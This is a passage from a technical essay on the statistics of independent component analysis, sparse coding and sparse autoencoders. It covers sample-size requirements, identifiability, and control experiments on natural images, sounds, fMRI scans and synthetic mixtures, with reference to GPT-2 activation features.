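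A false pattern may exist in noise and still be too hard for an algorithm to find. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, determine which distributions can be found in noise by algorithms whose output changes smoothly with their input, a class that includes many gradient-based methods. If there are $\alpha$ examples per dimension and the signs of the scores are ignored, their theorem implies that the mean squared gap between the scores and Gaussian values, matched by rank, can be at most $1/\alpha$. At 1,300 examples per dimension, the limit is about 0.0008. For a perfectly recovered concept present in 1% of examples, the gap is about 1.3, so sampling noise would be a very unlikely explanation for such a component. For weaker components, the simplest check is to measure the kurtosis again on new examples, where a direction fitted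 to noise loses its high kurtosis.

### How many examples FastICA needs

A shortage of examples can also hide a real source. Ricci and colleagues planted one non-Gaussian direction $v$ in Gaussian noise:

$$x = S\big(\sqrt{\beta}\,\nu v + z\big).$$

Here $\nu$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $z$ is the noise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the signal. The matrix $S$ whitens the data, so PCA cannot detect $v$. In 50 dimensions, with $\beta = 15$ and $d^2 = 2{,}500$ new examples at each step, FastICA made no progress. The overlap between its direction and $v$ (the cosine of the angle between them) stayed near 0.14, the typical value for a random direction. With $d^4 = 6.25$ million examples per step, FastICA found $v$ within a few steps.

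Ricci and colleagues prove that FastICA needs on the order of $d^4$ examples to recover $v$ in one step. The kurtosis version of the update, described earlier, suggests why. It multiplies the cube of the overlap by the kurtosis of the source. A random start has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, so the useful part of the update is about $d^{-3/2}$. The sampling error affects all $d$ coordinates, and its total length is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The useful part is larger than the error only if $n$ exceeds $d^4$, ignoring constants.

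Other algorithms need fewer examples. Stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, needs slightly more than $d^3$ if it uses each example once. Smoothing the loss by averaging it over directions far from the current one reduces this to about $d^2$. Smoothing helps because the original loss is almost flat near a random start. The reduction requires a measure of non-Gaussianity suited to the data. Kurtosis works in this model, but with the usual alternatives the method still needs about $d^3$ examples. Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, show that a number of examples proportional to $d$ would be enough with unlimited computation, but that algorithms based on low-degree polynomials need about $d^2$, up to a logarithmic factor.

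These rates appear to require large samples compared with those used in the studies described so far. The table also includes the 100,000 image patches used by Ricci and colleagues, who reduced the patches to 600 principal components and then learned edge-like filters by gradient descent.

| Data | Examples | Dimensions searched | $d^2$ | $d^3$ | $d^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly cash flow of shops | 140 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
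| *New York Times* articles (varimax) | 300,000 | 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 |
| ImageNet patches | 100,000 | 600 | 360,000 | 216 million | 130 billion |
| GPT-2 activations | 1 million | 768 | 590,000 | 453 million | 348 billion |

Liu and Han's financial component matched the meaning of new sentences, although they would have needed hundreds of thousands of times more data if the $d^4$ rate applied to GPT-2. That rate is close to a worst case for one model, in which FastICA starts from a random direction and has only one source to find. When the data have many sources, a random start is likely to be closer to one of them. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of 0.036 with any given source, but about 0.12 with the nearest of 768 perpendicular sources. In the rough calculation above, the number of examples needed falls with the sixth power of the overlap, so this difference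 alone reduces it more than a thousandfold. The number also falls with the square of the kurtosis, which is higher for rare concepts.

Ricci and colleagues tested FastICA on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. With $n = 2d$ patches it made no progress, but with $n = 2d^2$ it found a non-Gaussian direction from the start, faster than their theory predicts. They considered the lopsidedness of image data as an explanation, but the measures FastICA uses are symmetric and cannot detect it. In a simulation with a lopsided source of zero excess kurtosis, FastICA found nothing. A concept present in about 21% of examples is also lopsided with zero excess kurtosis, so FastICA may have difficulty finding it. Replacing the coin with a long-tailed Laplace variable didn't change the predicted rate, although it made small samples more variable.

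Ricci and colleagues' remaining explanation is that the signal in images is strong. They compared the average fourth power of the scores along an edge-like filter with that along a random direction. The ratio is 2 for a Laplace source in their model and tends to a larger value for photographs, though the estimate converges slowly as the patches grow. The explanation seems plausible, but the ratio doesn't separate the strength of one direction from the number of such directions. They leave models with several directions to future work.

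### Sources that depend on each other

More data does not help if the sources are dependent. After whitening, ICA can adjust only the angles of a rotation, and independence imposes many more conditions than there are angles. In two dimensions there is one angle, and independence requires $E[y_1^3y_2]$ and $E[y_1y_2^3]$ to be zero and $E[y_1^2y_2^2]$ to be one, among other conditions. An angle that satisfies all three exists if the sources are independent but may not if they are dependent, in which case ICA returns a compromise. In 768 dimensions there are 294,528 angles and about 14.6 billion conditions of this kind.

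Correlation between concepts causes one kind of failure. Texts that mention deposits probably mention withdrawals more often than other texts do. ICA components are uncorrelated by construction, so two of them cannot match both concepts exactly.

Shared variance is harder to notice because it leaves the scores uncorrelated. A patch of plain sky produces weak responses in nearly every edge filter, while a patch of foliage produces strong responses in many of them. Knowing that one response is large therefore says that others are probably large too, but not whether they are positive or negative. Researchers call this an *energy correlation*, where the energy is the square of the score. A simple model is

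$$y_i = \sigma u_i,$$

where the $u_i$ are independent standard Gaussians and $\sigma$ is a random scale that all the scores share, with $E[\sigma^2] = 1$. The covariance between $y_1^2$ and $y_2^2$ is then $\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2)$, and every score has excess kurtosis

$$\kappa(y_i) = 3E[\sigma^4] - 3 = 3\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2).$$

Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 9.1 for a tenth of the examples and 0.1 for the rest. The kurtosis is then about 22, over four times that of an on/off concept present in a tenth of the examples. But it is the same in every direction, because rotating the $u_i$ gives another set of independent Gaussians. ICA therefore cannot distinguish one rotation from another, and any directions it returns will have heavy tails. The scale $\sigma$ is a real hidden variable and may well be meaningful, as contrast is in a photograph, but it determines the length of the data vector, and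 no direction measures it.

In this model, knowing $y_2$ changes the spread of $y_1$ but leaves its average at zero. The model is therefore a simple example of the weaker condition in *Beyond independent component analysis*, under which non-Gaussianity isn't enough to recover the sources.

Shared variance also makes Diaconis and Freedman's result less useful for identifying exceptional directions, because their Gaussian limit requires examples of nearly equal length. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) gives the general case. Let $q$ be the number of dimensions. If the squared lengths of the examples, divided by $q$, approach some distribution $R$, and independent examples are nearly perpendicular, then most projections look like a mixture of Gaussians whose variances follow $R$. So when the lengths vary, the projection onto a random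 direction usually has heavy tails.

Independent sources can also have this effect if they are rare enough. Dümbgen and Zerial give an example with $q$ independent on/off coordinates, of which an average of $\lambda$ are active at once. Most projections are then mixtures of Gaussians whose variance follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, so their excess kurtosis is $3/\lambda$. For the 768 rare concepts considered earlier, $\lambda$ is 7.68 and the excess kurtosis is about 0.39, close to the earlier figure for a random direction. Single concepts still stood out in that example, but no direction stands out when the variance is shared by all directions. A component's kurtosis should therefore be compared with that of random directions in the same data, and not only with zero.

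Liu and Han rescale every activation to the same length, which reduces the problem, although whitening can make the lengths unequal again. Rescaling also can't remove changes in variance that only some directions share. For example, if texts about money increased the variance of 20 directions together, ICA could find the 20-dimensional subspace, but its axes within that subspace would be arbitrary. Texts about money would have large positive and negative scores on each axis, and a reader might label every axis "financial". The label would predict where the scores are large, so the axes could count as interpretable even though none was a source.

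### More sources than dimensions

ICA returns at most 768 components from 768-dimensional activations, while a language model may represent many more concepts than that. Suppose there are 10,000 independent sources of equal strength, with mixing columns that point in random directions. A direction can cancel at most 767 of them, so the score along it mixes at least 9,233. On average, a source accounts for only 768/10,000, or 7.7%, of the variance in its best direction's score. For a concept present in 1% of examples, this mixing reduces the kurtosis from 95 to about 0.6.

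Rarer concepts are easier to detect after mixing. In the same setting, a concept found in 1% of examples raises its best score by 2.8 standard deviations when present, compared with 8.8 for a concept found in 0.1%. A threshold would separate the rarer concept quite cleanly from the interference of the others. No linear method can apply such a threshold, but an SAE's encoder can, by setting small values to zero. The statistical explanation therefore gives a reason to expect sparse methods to do well here, provided that the data determine the dictionary.

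Part of the problem is whether a known dictionary $D$ determines the code of each example. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition in terms of the *spark* of $D$, the smallest number of its entries that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2m$, each example has at most one code with $m$ or fewer active entries. If two such codes rebuilt the same example, their difference would be a combination of at most $2m$ entries that sums to zero. Any $2m$ entries are linearly independent when the spark is greater than $2m$, so every coefficient in that combination must be zero and the two codes must be identical.

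Computing the spark is infeasible for large dictionaries, so researchers use stronger conditions that are easier to work with. One is low *coherence*, meaning that the largest absolute cosine $\mu$ between any two entries is small. A code is unique if it has fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ active entries. For 10,000 entries in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ must be at least 0.035, so the guarantee covers codes with at most 14 active entries. If two entries have a cosine of 0.8, perhaps those for the euro and pound signs, it covers only codes with one active entry. One would expect such high cosines between related concepts, although codes outside the guarantee may still be unique.

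Learning $D$ from the data is harder still. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* notes that even without noise, the true dictionary is identifiable only under strong assumptions about its structure. Sparsity can even favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose the true entries for "French" and "legal" are perpendicular and each has strength 1 in French legal texts. Using both gives a total of 2 under the usual penalty. A single entry halfway between them can reconstruct the same activation with a coefficient of 1.41, so adding it lowers the loss if the dictionary has room for it. The new entry would be easy to interpret as "French legal texts", but it combines two sources.

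Recent work gives conditions under which SAEs avoid such errors. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Cui and colleagues (2026) proved that SAEs recover extremely sparse features whose directions have dot products of zero or less. If every pair must meet this condition, a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions, or 1,536 in GPT-2 Small, which is far fewer than the number of entries in many SAEs. Tang and colleagues (2025) studied an approximation to the SAE loss that is valid when features are sparse enough, and showed that only the true features minimise it. Both results assume that sparse features generated the data, so they cannot show that a language model's activations have this form. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* instead examines what an optimal dictionary must look like when the data do not meet such assumptions.

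Researchers also know little about whether trained SAEs satisfy the classical conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that sparse coding needs a dictionary with low coherence or the *restricted isometry property*, which means that the entries in any small set are nearly perpendicular to one another. The encoder is a further difficulty, because finding the best sparse code is hard even when the dictionary is known. The usual SAE encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and then applies a simple cutoff. The paper argues that this is too limited to learn the usual sparse-coding solutions, which are the only ones with a practical theory of identifiability. An SAE could therefore have a good dictionary and still assign the wrong features to an example.

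## Image experiments that change the data and keep the method

Photographs are useful for testing whether a method's features change with the distribution of the data, because researchers can make artificial images that share some statistics of photographs but lack others. The features are also easy to inspect, because a direction in pixel space has one weight per pixel, and researchers can print those weights as a small picture, called a *filter*.

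### Filters from natural scenes

This line of work began with simple cells, a class of neurons in the mammalian primary visual cortex. Each cell responds to light in one small region (it is *localised*), at one angle (*oriented*), and within a limited range of coarse or fine detail. In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, Field (1987) asked whether these preferences suit the images that animals see. He photographed six scenes in England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads, and digitised them at 256 × 256 pixels.

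Field didn't learn any filters. He described the photographs with Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out away from a centre:

$$g(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2W^2}-\frac{y^2}{2L^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x+\theta).$$

A filter with a small width $W$ is precise in position but responds to many frequencies $f$, and one with a large width does the reverse. Field varied this trade-off while keeping the number of filters roughly equal to the number of pixels, and measured how much of the total variance came from the most active few percent of the filters. For nearly all the scenes, this share was largest when each filter covered between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves (doublings of frequency), which is similar to the bandwidths of simple cells.

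Field also analysed two artificial images the same way. In one, each pixel had a 1% chance of containing a dot, and the most active filters accounted for more of the variance as the filters became narrower in space. The other image was a sum of ten sine waves, and the most active filters' share of the variance rose as the filters became wider. So whether a filter's output is sparse depends on the images as well as the filter. Field warned that six photographs were far too few to prove anything about natural scenes in general.

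Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, let an algorithm learn the filters. They took ten photographs of the American northwest, evened out the frequencies, damped the finest detail, and cut 16 × 16 patches from the results. They then ran sparse coding with 192 dictionary entries, replacing the usual penalty $|z_i|$ on each activity with $\log(1+(z_i/c)^2)$, where $c$ is a scaling constant. Two other penalties, including the absolute value, gave similar results. The entries began as random patterns. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority were localised, and the entries were also oriented and selective for scale, with an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves.

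The activities were already sparse with the random dictionary (kurtosis 7.0), because the penalty pushes them towards zero whatever the entries look like. Learning from photographs made them much sparser (kurtosis 20).

Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on three sets of artificial images. One set consisted of independently active pixels, another of independently active gratings that crossed the whole image, and the third of overlapping Gabor functions. The algorithm started from random entries each time and recovered the components that made up the images. This is evidence against the idea that a sparsity penalty produces edge-like filters from any input.

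Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, obtained similar results with ICA. They took 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four scenes of trees and leaves. Their algorithm passes each filter's output through an S-shaped function and maximises the joint entropy of the transformed outputs. Joint entropy is high when each transformed output is spread evenly over its range and is independent of the others. The S-shaped function they used suits sparse sources.

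Most of the 144 filters were localised and oriented, but some were localised checkerboards and one responded to overall brightness. The average excess kurtosis of the outputs was 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for filters that whiten the image while staying centred on single pixels. Chance doesn't explain a gap of this size, because a search through Gaussian noise with this many patches and pixels would find an excess kurtosis of only about 1.2, by the estimate $d^2/n$ from the previous section. Bell and Sejnowski also repeated the training from several random starting points and got qualitatively similar results.

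Bell and Sejnowski's filters were mostly very thin, while Olshausen and Field's covered several scales. Part of the difference came from preprocessing. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on Olshausen's preprocessed images, the dictionary entries became localised patches at several scales, much like the ones sparse coding had found.

### Noise with the same spectrum

A photograph can be written as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. For one row of pixels,

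$$I(x)=\sum_k A_k\cos(kx+\theta_k).$$

The covariance between two pixels a distance $r$ apart, averaged over all positions, is $\sum_k \tfrac12 A_k^2\cos(kr)$, which does not depend on the phases $\theta_k$. Replacing the phases with random numbers therefore preserves the power spectrum and the covariances but destroys any structure that depended on how the waves lined up.

Edges depend on how the phases of an image's component waves line up. The waves $\sin x$, $\tfrac13\sin 3x$, $\tfrac15\sin 5x$ and so on add up to a square wave, which jumps where they all cross zero together. Shifting each wave by a random amount leaves an irregular ripple with the same spectrum but no regular jump. Bell and Sejnowski point out that an image is still recognisable after its amplitudes are flattened, but looks like noise without its phases.

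Olshausen and Field report a control of this kind for PCA. Field had found that the amplitudes in his photographs fall roughly as one over the frequency. PCA on noise with the same amplitudes but random phases gave components that looked identical to those from natural scenes. The first few components look oriented in both cases, so their orientation cannot come from edges. They are combinations of a few low-frequency waves.

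In theory, ICA should give a different result. Scrambling the phases of a whole large photograph makes each pixel a sum of many independent waves, so its distribution is close to Gaussian. Whitened Gaussian data have no preferred rotation, so the filters ICA returned would depend on the starting point and on chance patterns in the sample, and there would be no reason for them to be edges.

Sparse coding can still favour some directions over others in Gaussian data that have not been whitened. If two perpendicular directions have variances of 9 and 1, the total average absolute activity is proportional to 3 + 1 = 4 along them, and to √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5 along the pair at 45 degrees to them. With perpendicular entries and exact reconstruction, an absolute-value penalty therefore favours the principal components. In scrambled photographs, these components are waves that cross the whole patch, so sparse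 coding should also lose its edge filters. These are predictions, since neither Olshausen and Field nor Bell and Sejnowski report running their own learning algorithm on scrambled photographs.

It also matters whether the whole photograph is scrambled at once or each patch is scrambled separately. Scrambling the whole photograph spreads its contrast evenly, so sky and foliage end up with the same texture. Scrambling each patch separately preserves the differences in contrast between patches, so filter outputs can be heavy-tailed even though no edges remain.

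### Kurtosis from varying contrast

In 1996, Baddeley argued that natural images vary in local contrast, and that this variation alone predicts the kurtosis of the responses of almost any filter whose weights sum to zero. Such a filter gives responses near zero in flat regions and large responses in busy ones. High kurtosis would then not show that a filter had found anything interesting, which is a problem for the sparsity explanation.

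Bell and Sejnowski's figures partly support him. PCA does not optimize for kurtosis, and its filters do not resemble edges, yet the filters' outputs have an excess kurtosis of 3.74. But oriented filters from several random starts would be surprising if the data differed from a Gaussian only by a random scale shared by all scores, as in the previous section's model.

Contrast also varies within a patch, and this makes the objection stronger. Suppose that pixel $j$ of a whitened image is $\sigma_j u_j$, where the $u_j$ are independent standard Gaussians and $\sigma_j$ is the local contrast, with $E[\sigma_j^2]=1$. A filter with weights $w_j$ and length one then has excess kurtosis

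$$\kappa = 3\,\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2\Big).$$

If all the filter's weights lie in one region of uniform contrast, the excess kurtosis of its output is $3\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2)$. If they are spread equally over four regions with independent contrasts, it is a quarter of that. A search for high kurtosis would therefore confine the filter to a single region, even though the image contains no edges. Localisation alone is thus weak evidence that a method has responded to edges.

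Orientation is harder to explain in this way. Under the model, every arrangement of weights within a region of uniform contrast has the same kurtosis, so a horizontal filter has no advantage over a random one. The whitening filters that Bell and Sejnowski tested are even more localised than the ICA filters but have no orientation, and their kurtosis is less than half as high. This suggests that oriented structure contributes a good deal beyond contrast, although the two kinds of filter also differ in size.

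Even so, the oriented structure need not consist of sharp edges. Grass and bark contain many lines at similar angles, so the strength of each orientation varies from place to place. An oriented filter's responses could therefore be sparse even if the phases were random. Running ICA on images that keep the local strength of every orientation and scale but have scrambled phases would settle this. If ICA still returned oriented filters, sharp edges would not be necessary.

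Baddeley also objected that the filter with the highest kurtosis is a poor model of a neuron. Among the filters he tried, the one with the highest kurtosis was the difference between two neighbouring pixels, which also had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. Bell and Sejnowski concede that their thin filters support this objection to some extent, though they question whether such filters are unlike the brain's.

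The objection is strongest against inferring interesting structure from a filter's high kurtosis. It is weaker against the claim that image statistics determine the filters, because varying contrast is itself one of those statistics. The question is then which non-Gaussian property of the images is responsible for the filters.

### Opaque shapes

Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, studied artificial images that have edges but no recognisable objects. Their *dead leaves* model, named after the way leaves cover the ground, adds shapes such as disks in layers. Each shape has a random position and size and hides what lies beneath it. If the sizes are chosen suitably, the images have the same statistics at every magnification. Lee and colleagues compared the model with two large databases of natural images and found excellent qualitative and good quantitative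 agreement, including in the distributions of filter responses.

A short calculation shows how opaque shapes produce sparse outputs. Suppose every disk has a single shade of grey, drawn from a uniform distribution. The shade of one pixel then has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. The difference between two neighbouring pixels is zero unless a boundary runs between them. If that happens for a fraction $p$ of the pairs, the difference has excess kurtosis

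$$\kappa=\frac{2.4}{p}-3,$$

which is 21 when $p$ is 10%. In Gaussian noise with the same covariances, the same difference has an excess kurtosis of zero. Phase scrambling would destroy this sparsity, while the dead leaves model has it without any content from the original scenes.

Lee and colleagues compared statistics, not learned filters, so their results do not directly show that ICA would find edge filters in dead leaves images. It probably would, at least if the disks were usually larger than the patches. Each patch would then often contain one boundary or none, so a long filter would respond strongly to the few patches with a boundary lined up with it and weakly to the rest.

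However, such filters would not recover the sources, which in a dead-leaves image are the independent disks, each with a position, size and shade. When one disk covers another, the pixel takes the shade of the upper disk instead of the sum of the two, which violates the linear model $x=As$. The edge filters would describe the images usefully but would not correspond to any of the variables used to generate them. The same is true of photographs, where objects also hide one another.

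### Matching the covariances exactly

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, built an experiment around the covariance control. They began with smooth Gaussian images of 28 × 28 pixels and passed each pixel $z$ through a squashing function,

$$x=\frac{\psi(gz)}{Z(g)},$$

where $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at one. If the gain $g$ is small, the image stays nearly Gaussian. If it is large, most pixels end up near one of two values, and the image becomes a pattern of sharp-edged blobs.

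Squashing also changes the covariances, so Ingrosso and Goldt calculated the new covariances and drew Gaussian control images that matched them. If they had used the original smooth images as the control, both the covariances and the higher-order statistics would have differed.

A small neural network with 100 hidden units and no sparsity penalty learned to distinguish two classes of image, one with correlations extending over 2.8 pixels and the other over 5.6. This task is supervised, unlike ICA or sparse coding. But the squashed images and their Gaussian controls had the same labels, so the labels cannot explain a difference in results between the two.

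To measure localisation, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if all of a unit's weight is on one pixel and 1/784 if the weight is spread evenly over the image. On the squashed images, about half of the hidden units developed localised filters, and the others learned wave patterns. On the Gaussian controls, every unit learned wave patterns, and the ratio stayed close to zero throughout training. The network classified both kinds of image well, with slightly lower accuracy on the controls.

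Ingrosso and Goldt identified the statistic responsible using a simplified version with a single unit. The average product of four pixels is the sum of a part that follows from the covariances and a remainder, the fourth-order cumulant, which is zero for Gaussian data. The unit learned a localised filter when its training equation included the cumulant, but the filter spread out when they deleted that term and kept everything else.

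The outputs of these filters are non-Gaussian but not sparse. As the filters became localised, the excess kurtosis of the units' inputs fell below zero, whereas a sparsity penalty would favour positive values. A filter confined to a few neighbouring pixels mostly covers one blob at a time, so its output tends towards two values, while a wide filter averages over many blobs and its output is closer to Gaussian.

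### Which distributions produce localised filters

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, asked what property of the pixels decides the outcome. They analysed a single unit early in training, for images in which distant pixels are nearly independent. The push on the weight of pixel $i$ depends on $a_i$, the correlation between that pixel and the unit's weighted sum. For pixels with variance one, expanding their formula to third order gives

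$$\varphi(a)\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\left(a-\frac{\kappa}{6}a^3\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis of the pixel values, as distinct from the filter's output.

With $\kappa=-2$, a pixel whose correlation is 0.9 gets a push 27% larger than one proportional to its correlation, while a pixel at 0.3 gets only 3% extra. This favours pixels near the current peak, and a bump forms. With positive $\kappa$, the cubic term has the opposite effect and flattens any bump. Lufkin and colleagues confirmed this across 30 random initialisations and two families of distributions with adjustable kurtosis. The unit's filters were strongly localised when the kurtosis was clearly negative and spread out when it was positive.

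| Method | Pixel distribution | Excess kurtosis of pixels | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single unit | two values | −2 | localised |
| Ten units, all weights trained | adjustable family | −1.17 | mostly localised |
| Ten units, output weights fixed | adjustable family | −0.93 | localised |
| Ten units, output weights fixed | adjustable family | 3.28 | waves |
| Single unit | Student's $t$ with a shared scale | infinite | waves |
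| FastICA | adjustable family | 7.66 | localised |

The row for Student's $t$ is relevant to Baddeley's objection. This distribution is *elliptical*, meaning a Gaussian-like cloud multiplied by a random scale that all pixels share, as in the simple model of contrast. Every filter's output then has infinite kurtosis, yet Lufkin and colleagues prove that the unit's weights settle into a wave, under a mild condition on the covariances. In simulations with three elliptical distributions, the learned filters differed from a fitted wave by less than 10%. Shared contrast can therefore make outputs arbitrarily heavy-tailed without producing localised filters. The result doesn't cover contrast that varies across an image, the case where the earlier calculation favoured small filters.

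FastICA found localised filters where the network would have learned waves, because it searches for any departure from a Gaussian distribution, whether positive or negative. Which non-Gaussian inputs produce localised filters therefore depends on the method.

None of the networks in these two papers learned oriented edge filters. Lufkin and colleagues note that orientation is missing from their model, and their analysis covers one-dimensional inputs, where a filter can have a position and a width but no angle. So the tightest control on covariance supports a claim only about localisation. The evidence for oriented edges comes from photographs and from artificial images built from oriented parts.

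### Different sounds, different filters

Lewicki (2002), in *Efficient coding of natural sounds*, made the same kind of comparison by applying ICA to short stretches of natural recordings. Each learned filter was a waveform. Animal vocalisations produced long waves, similar to Fourier components, that capture pitch precisely but timing only roughly. Environmental sounds such as cracking twigs produced brief waveforms that capture timing precisely, especially at high frequencies. Speech produced filters between these two types.

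An animal call often holds a pitch for a while, so a few long waves describe it well. A snapping twig makes a very brief sound that contains many frequencies, so brief filters describe it more efficiently. Field's two artificial images differ in a similar way, since one contains sine waves and the other contains isolated dots. Lewicki's comparison is less controlled than Ingrosso and Goldt's, because calls and twigs differ in their spectra as well as in their higher-order statistics. But it extends the result to hearing and to sounds that nobody designed for the experiment.

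### From edges to concepts

The statistical explanation accounts well for edge filters. ICA and sparse coding on raw pixels involve no trained network that could supply the structure. Readers are also unlikely to be imagining it, because the printed weights show that a filter is localised and oriented, and bandwidths and participation ratios measure such properties without a written label. The method's design still affects the result, as the thin filters of Bell and Sejnowski show, but changing the images changes the filters far more than the design alone would predict.

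This success does not readily extend to features such as the financial direction in GPT-2, because an edge is a pattern of pixels. The label "dark on the left, light on the right, at this position" predicts a filter's response because it describes the filter's own weights. No such description is available for money, which can appear in a text through any number of words. An edge filter also responds equally to the outline of a cup, the shadow next to it and a stripe painted on it. People who call the filter interpretable mean that they understand what it computes, not that it identifies what is in the picture.

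Field wrote in 1987 that "one should be hesitant in describing such behavior as feature detection", because his analysis gave no preference to any object or event that might matter to an animal. Bell and Sejnowski likewise call edges only the first level of invariance in images. Recognising an object after it has moved, turned or passed into shade probably requires nonlinear methods, so linear filters of pixels are unlikely to include a direction for cups.

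The controls also can't fully separate the effect of a feature's statistics from the effect of its meaning. Scrambling the phases of a photograph removes its edges along with its trees, rocks and animals, so a method would lose its edge filters whether it selected features by their statistics or somehow favoured meaningful structure. Dead leaves images partly separate these explanations because they keep the edges and leave out the objects. A more informative test for concepts would use data containing something meaningful with a Gaussian distribution and something meaningless with a sparse one. Photographs can't be used for this test, because nobody can change the distribution of the trees in them while keeping the trees recognisable.

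## Artificial mixtures whose sources are known

An experimenter who generates the data can choose every property of the sources, which is impossible with photographs. Usually, the experimenter draws source values $s$ at random, mixes them with a known matrix $A$, gives the algorithm only the mixtures $x = As$, and compares its output with the sources. Recovery can then be measured, for example by the cosine between a true direction and the nearest learned one, without anyone judging whether a feature makes sense. The experimenter can also make the sources sparser while keeping them independent, or make them overlap while keeping each one's distribution the same.

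Artificially generated sources usually don't represent any concept. When they don't, a method that recovers them must be selecting them by their statistical properties.

### Sparse or independent brain maps

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers often use ICA to split a scan into a sum of spatial maps, each with its own time course, and treat every voxel as one example. The standard justification is that the maps are independent. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that the two most widely used algorithms, FastICA and InfoMax, instead succeed because the maps are sparse. InfoMax is the entropy-maximising method that Bell and Sejnowski ran on photographs.

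Sparse maps that barely overlap are also close to independent, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart using real scans. Daubechies and colleagues therefore built artificial images. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels and combines two components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, each with a rectangular active region, or box. Pixel values come from a logistic distribution (similar to a bell curve, but with longer tails) centred on 2 inside the box and on −1 outside it. The algorithms receive two mixtures, $0.5C_1 + 0.5C_2$ and $0.3C_1 + 0.7C_2$.

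Two such components are independent if the boxes overlap as much as chance would predict, so boxes that cover 15% and 20% of the image must share 3% of it. Moving one box changes the dependence without changing either component's distribution. Daubechies and colleagues also varied the spread of the values inside the boxes.

| Position of the boxes | Scale inside the boxes | Independent? | FastICA and InfoMax |
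|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing 3% of the image | 1 | yes | separate them |
| Sharing 3% of the image | 0.5 | yes | fail |
| No overlap | 1 | no | separate them |
| No overlap | 0.5 | no | separate them |

So with the narrower spread, both algorithms failed on independent components and succeeded on dependent ones. A slower ICA algorithm, which also learns the shape of each component's distribution, separated the independent pair but did less well on the dependent pair, which had no overlap.

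Daubechies and colleagues then changed the size of the boxes and slid one across the other in small steps. When the boxes covered 4% and 5% of the image, both algorithms recovered the components at every position, even when the boxes overlapped heavily. With medium boxes (15% and 20%) and large ones (48% and 50%), FastICA did best at the position where the components were independent, and InfoMax succeeded only when the boxes overlapped little or not at all. They concluded that sparsity matters much more than independence.

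Daubechies and colleagues tested the same idea on brain scans of three people watching flashing checkerboard wedges, each spanning 120 degrees of a disk. Two wedges that share 40 degrees are independent within the disk, because the overlap is a third of each wedge and each wedge is a third of the disk. In other sessions the wedges shared more of the disk or none of it. The researchers ran ICA algorithms on the voxels that responded to the disk, on a larger region, and on the whole brain. Each wedge's response is sparser in a larger region because it fills a smaller share of the voxels. In most cases the algorithms did better as the region grew, and whether the wedges were independent made little difference.

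Another of their analyses used brain scans of people looking at faces, houses, cats and five other kinds of image. The brain's responses to these categories overlap heavily. Both algorithms returned a single component that followed the whole schedule of pictures and pauses, with no separate component for any category. The maps distinguished the categories only after the researchers sorted the recordings by category and ran ICA on each one separately. Faces are highly meaningful to people, so ICA did not preferentially find meaningful components here.

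### What the algorithms assume about a source

In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) argued that the box experiments did not test what they were meant to test. In ICA, a source is the whole component, including the background, so its distribution is a mixture of two logistic distributions whose shape depends on the size of the box. InfoMax in its usual setting assumes a single peak and long tails, and the version of FastICA that Daubechies and colleagues used relies on kurtosis. But for medium and large boxes, the mixture has two peaks and almost no excess kurtosis.

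Calhoun and colleagues generated new sources with these distributions and made them independent in every case. They averaged over 100 sets of sources, each with its own random mixing matrix, whereas the original simulations used one fixed matrix. They also added a version of InfoMax set for short-tailed sources and the ICA-EBM algorithm, which can handle both short and long tails. The error score in the table runs from 0 (perfect) to 1, and they count scores below 0.1 as good.

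| Boxes | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | InfoMax, long-tailed setting | FastICA | InfoMax, short-tailed setting | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The large boxes are the most informative case. Each source is active on about half of the pixels, so it isn't sparse, yet ICA-EBM recovers it almost perfectly. FastICA fails because the kurtosis of the sources is close to zero.

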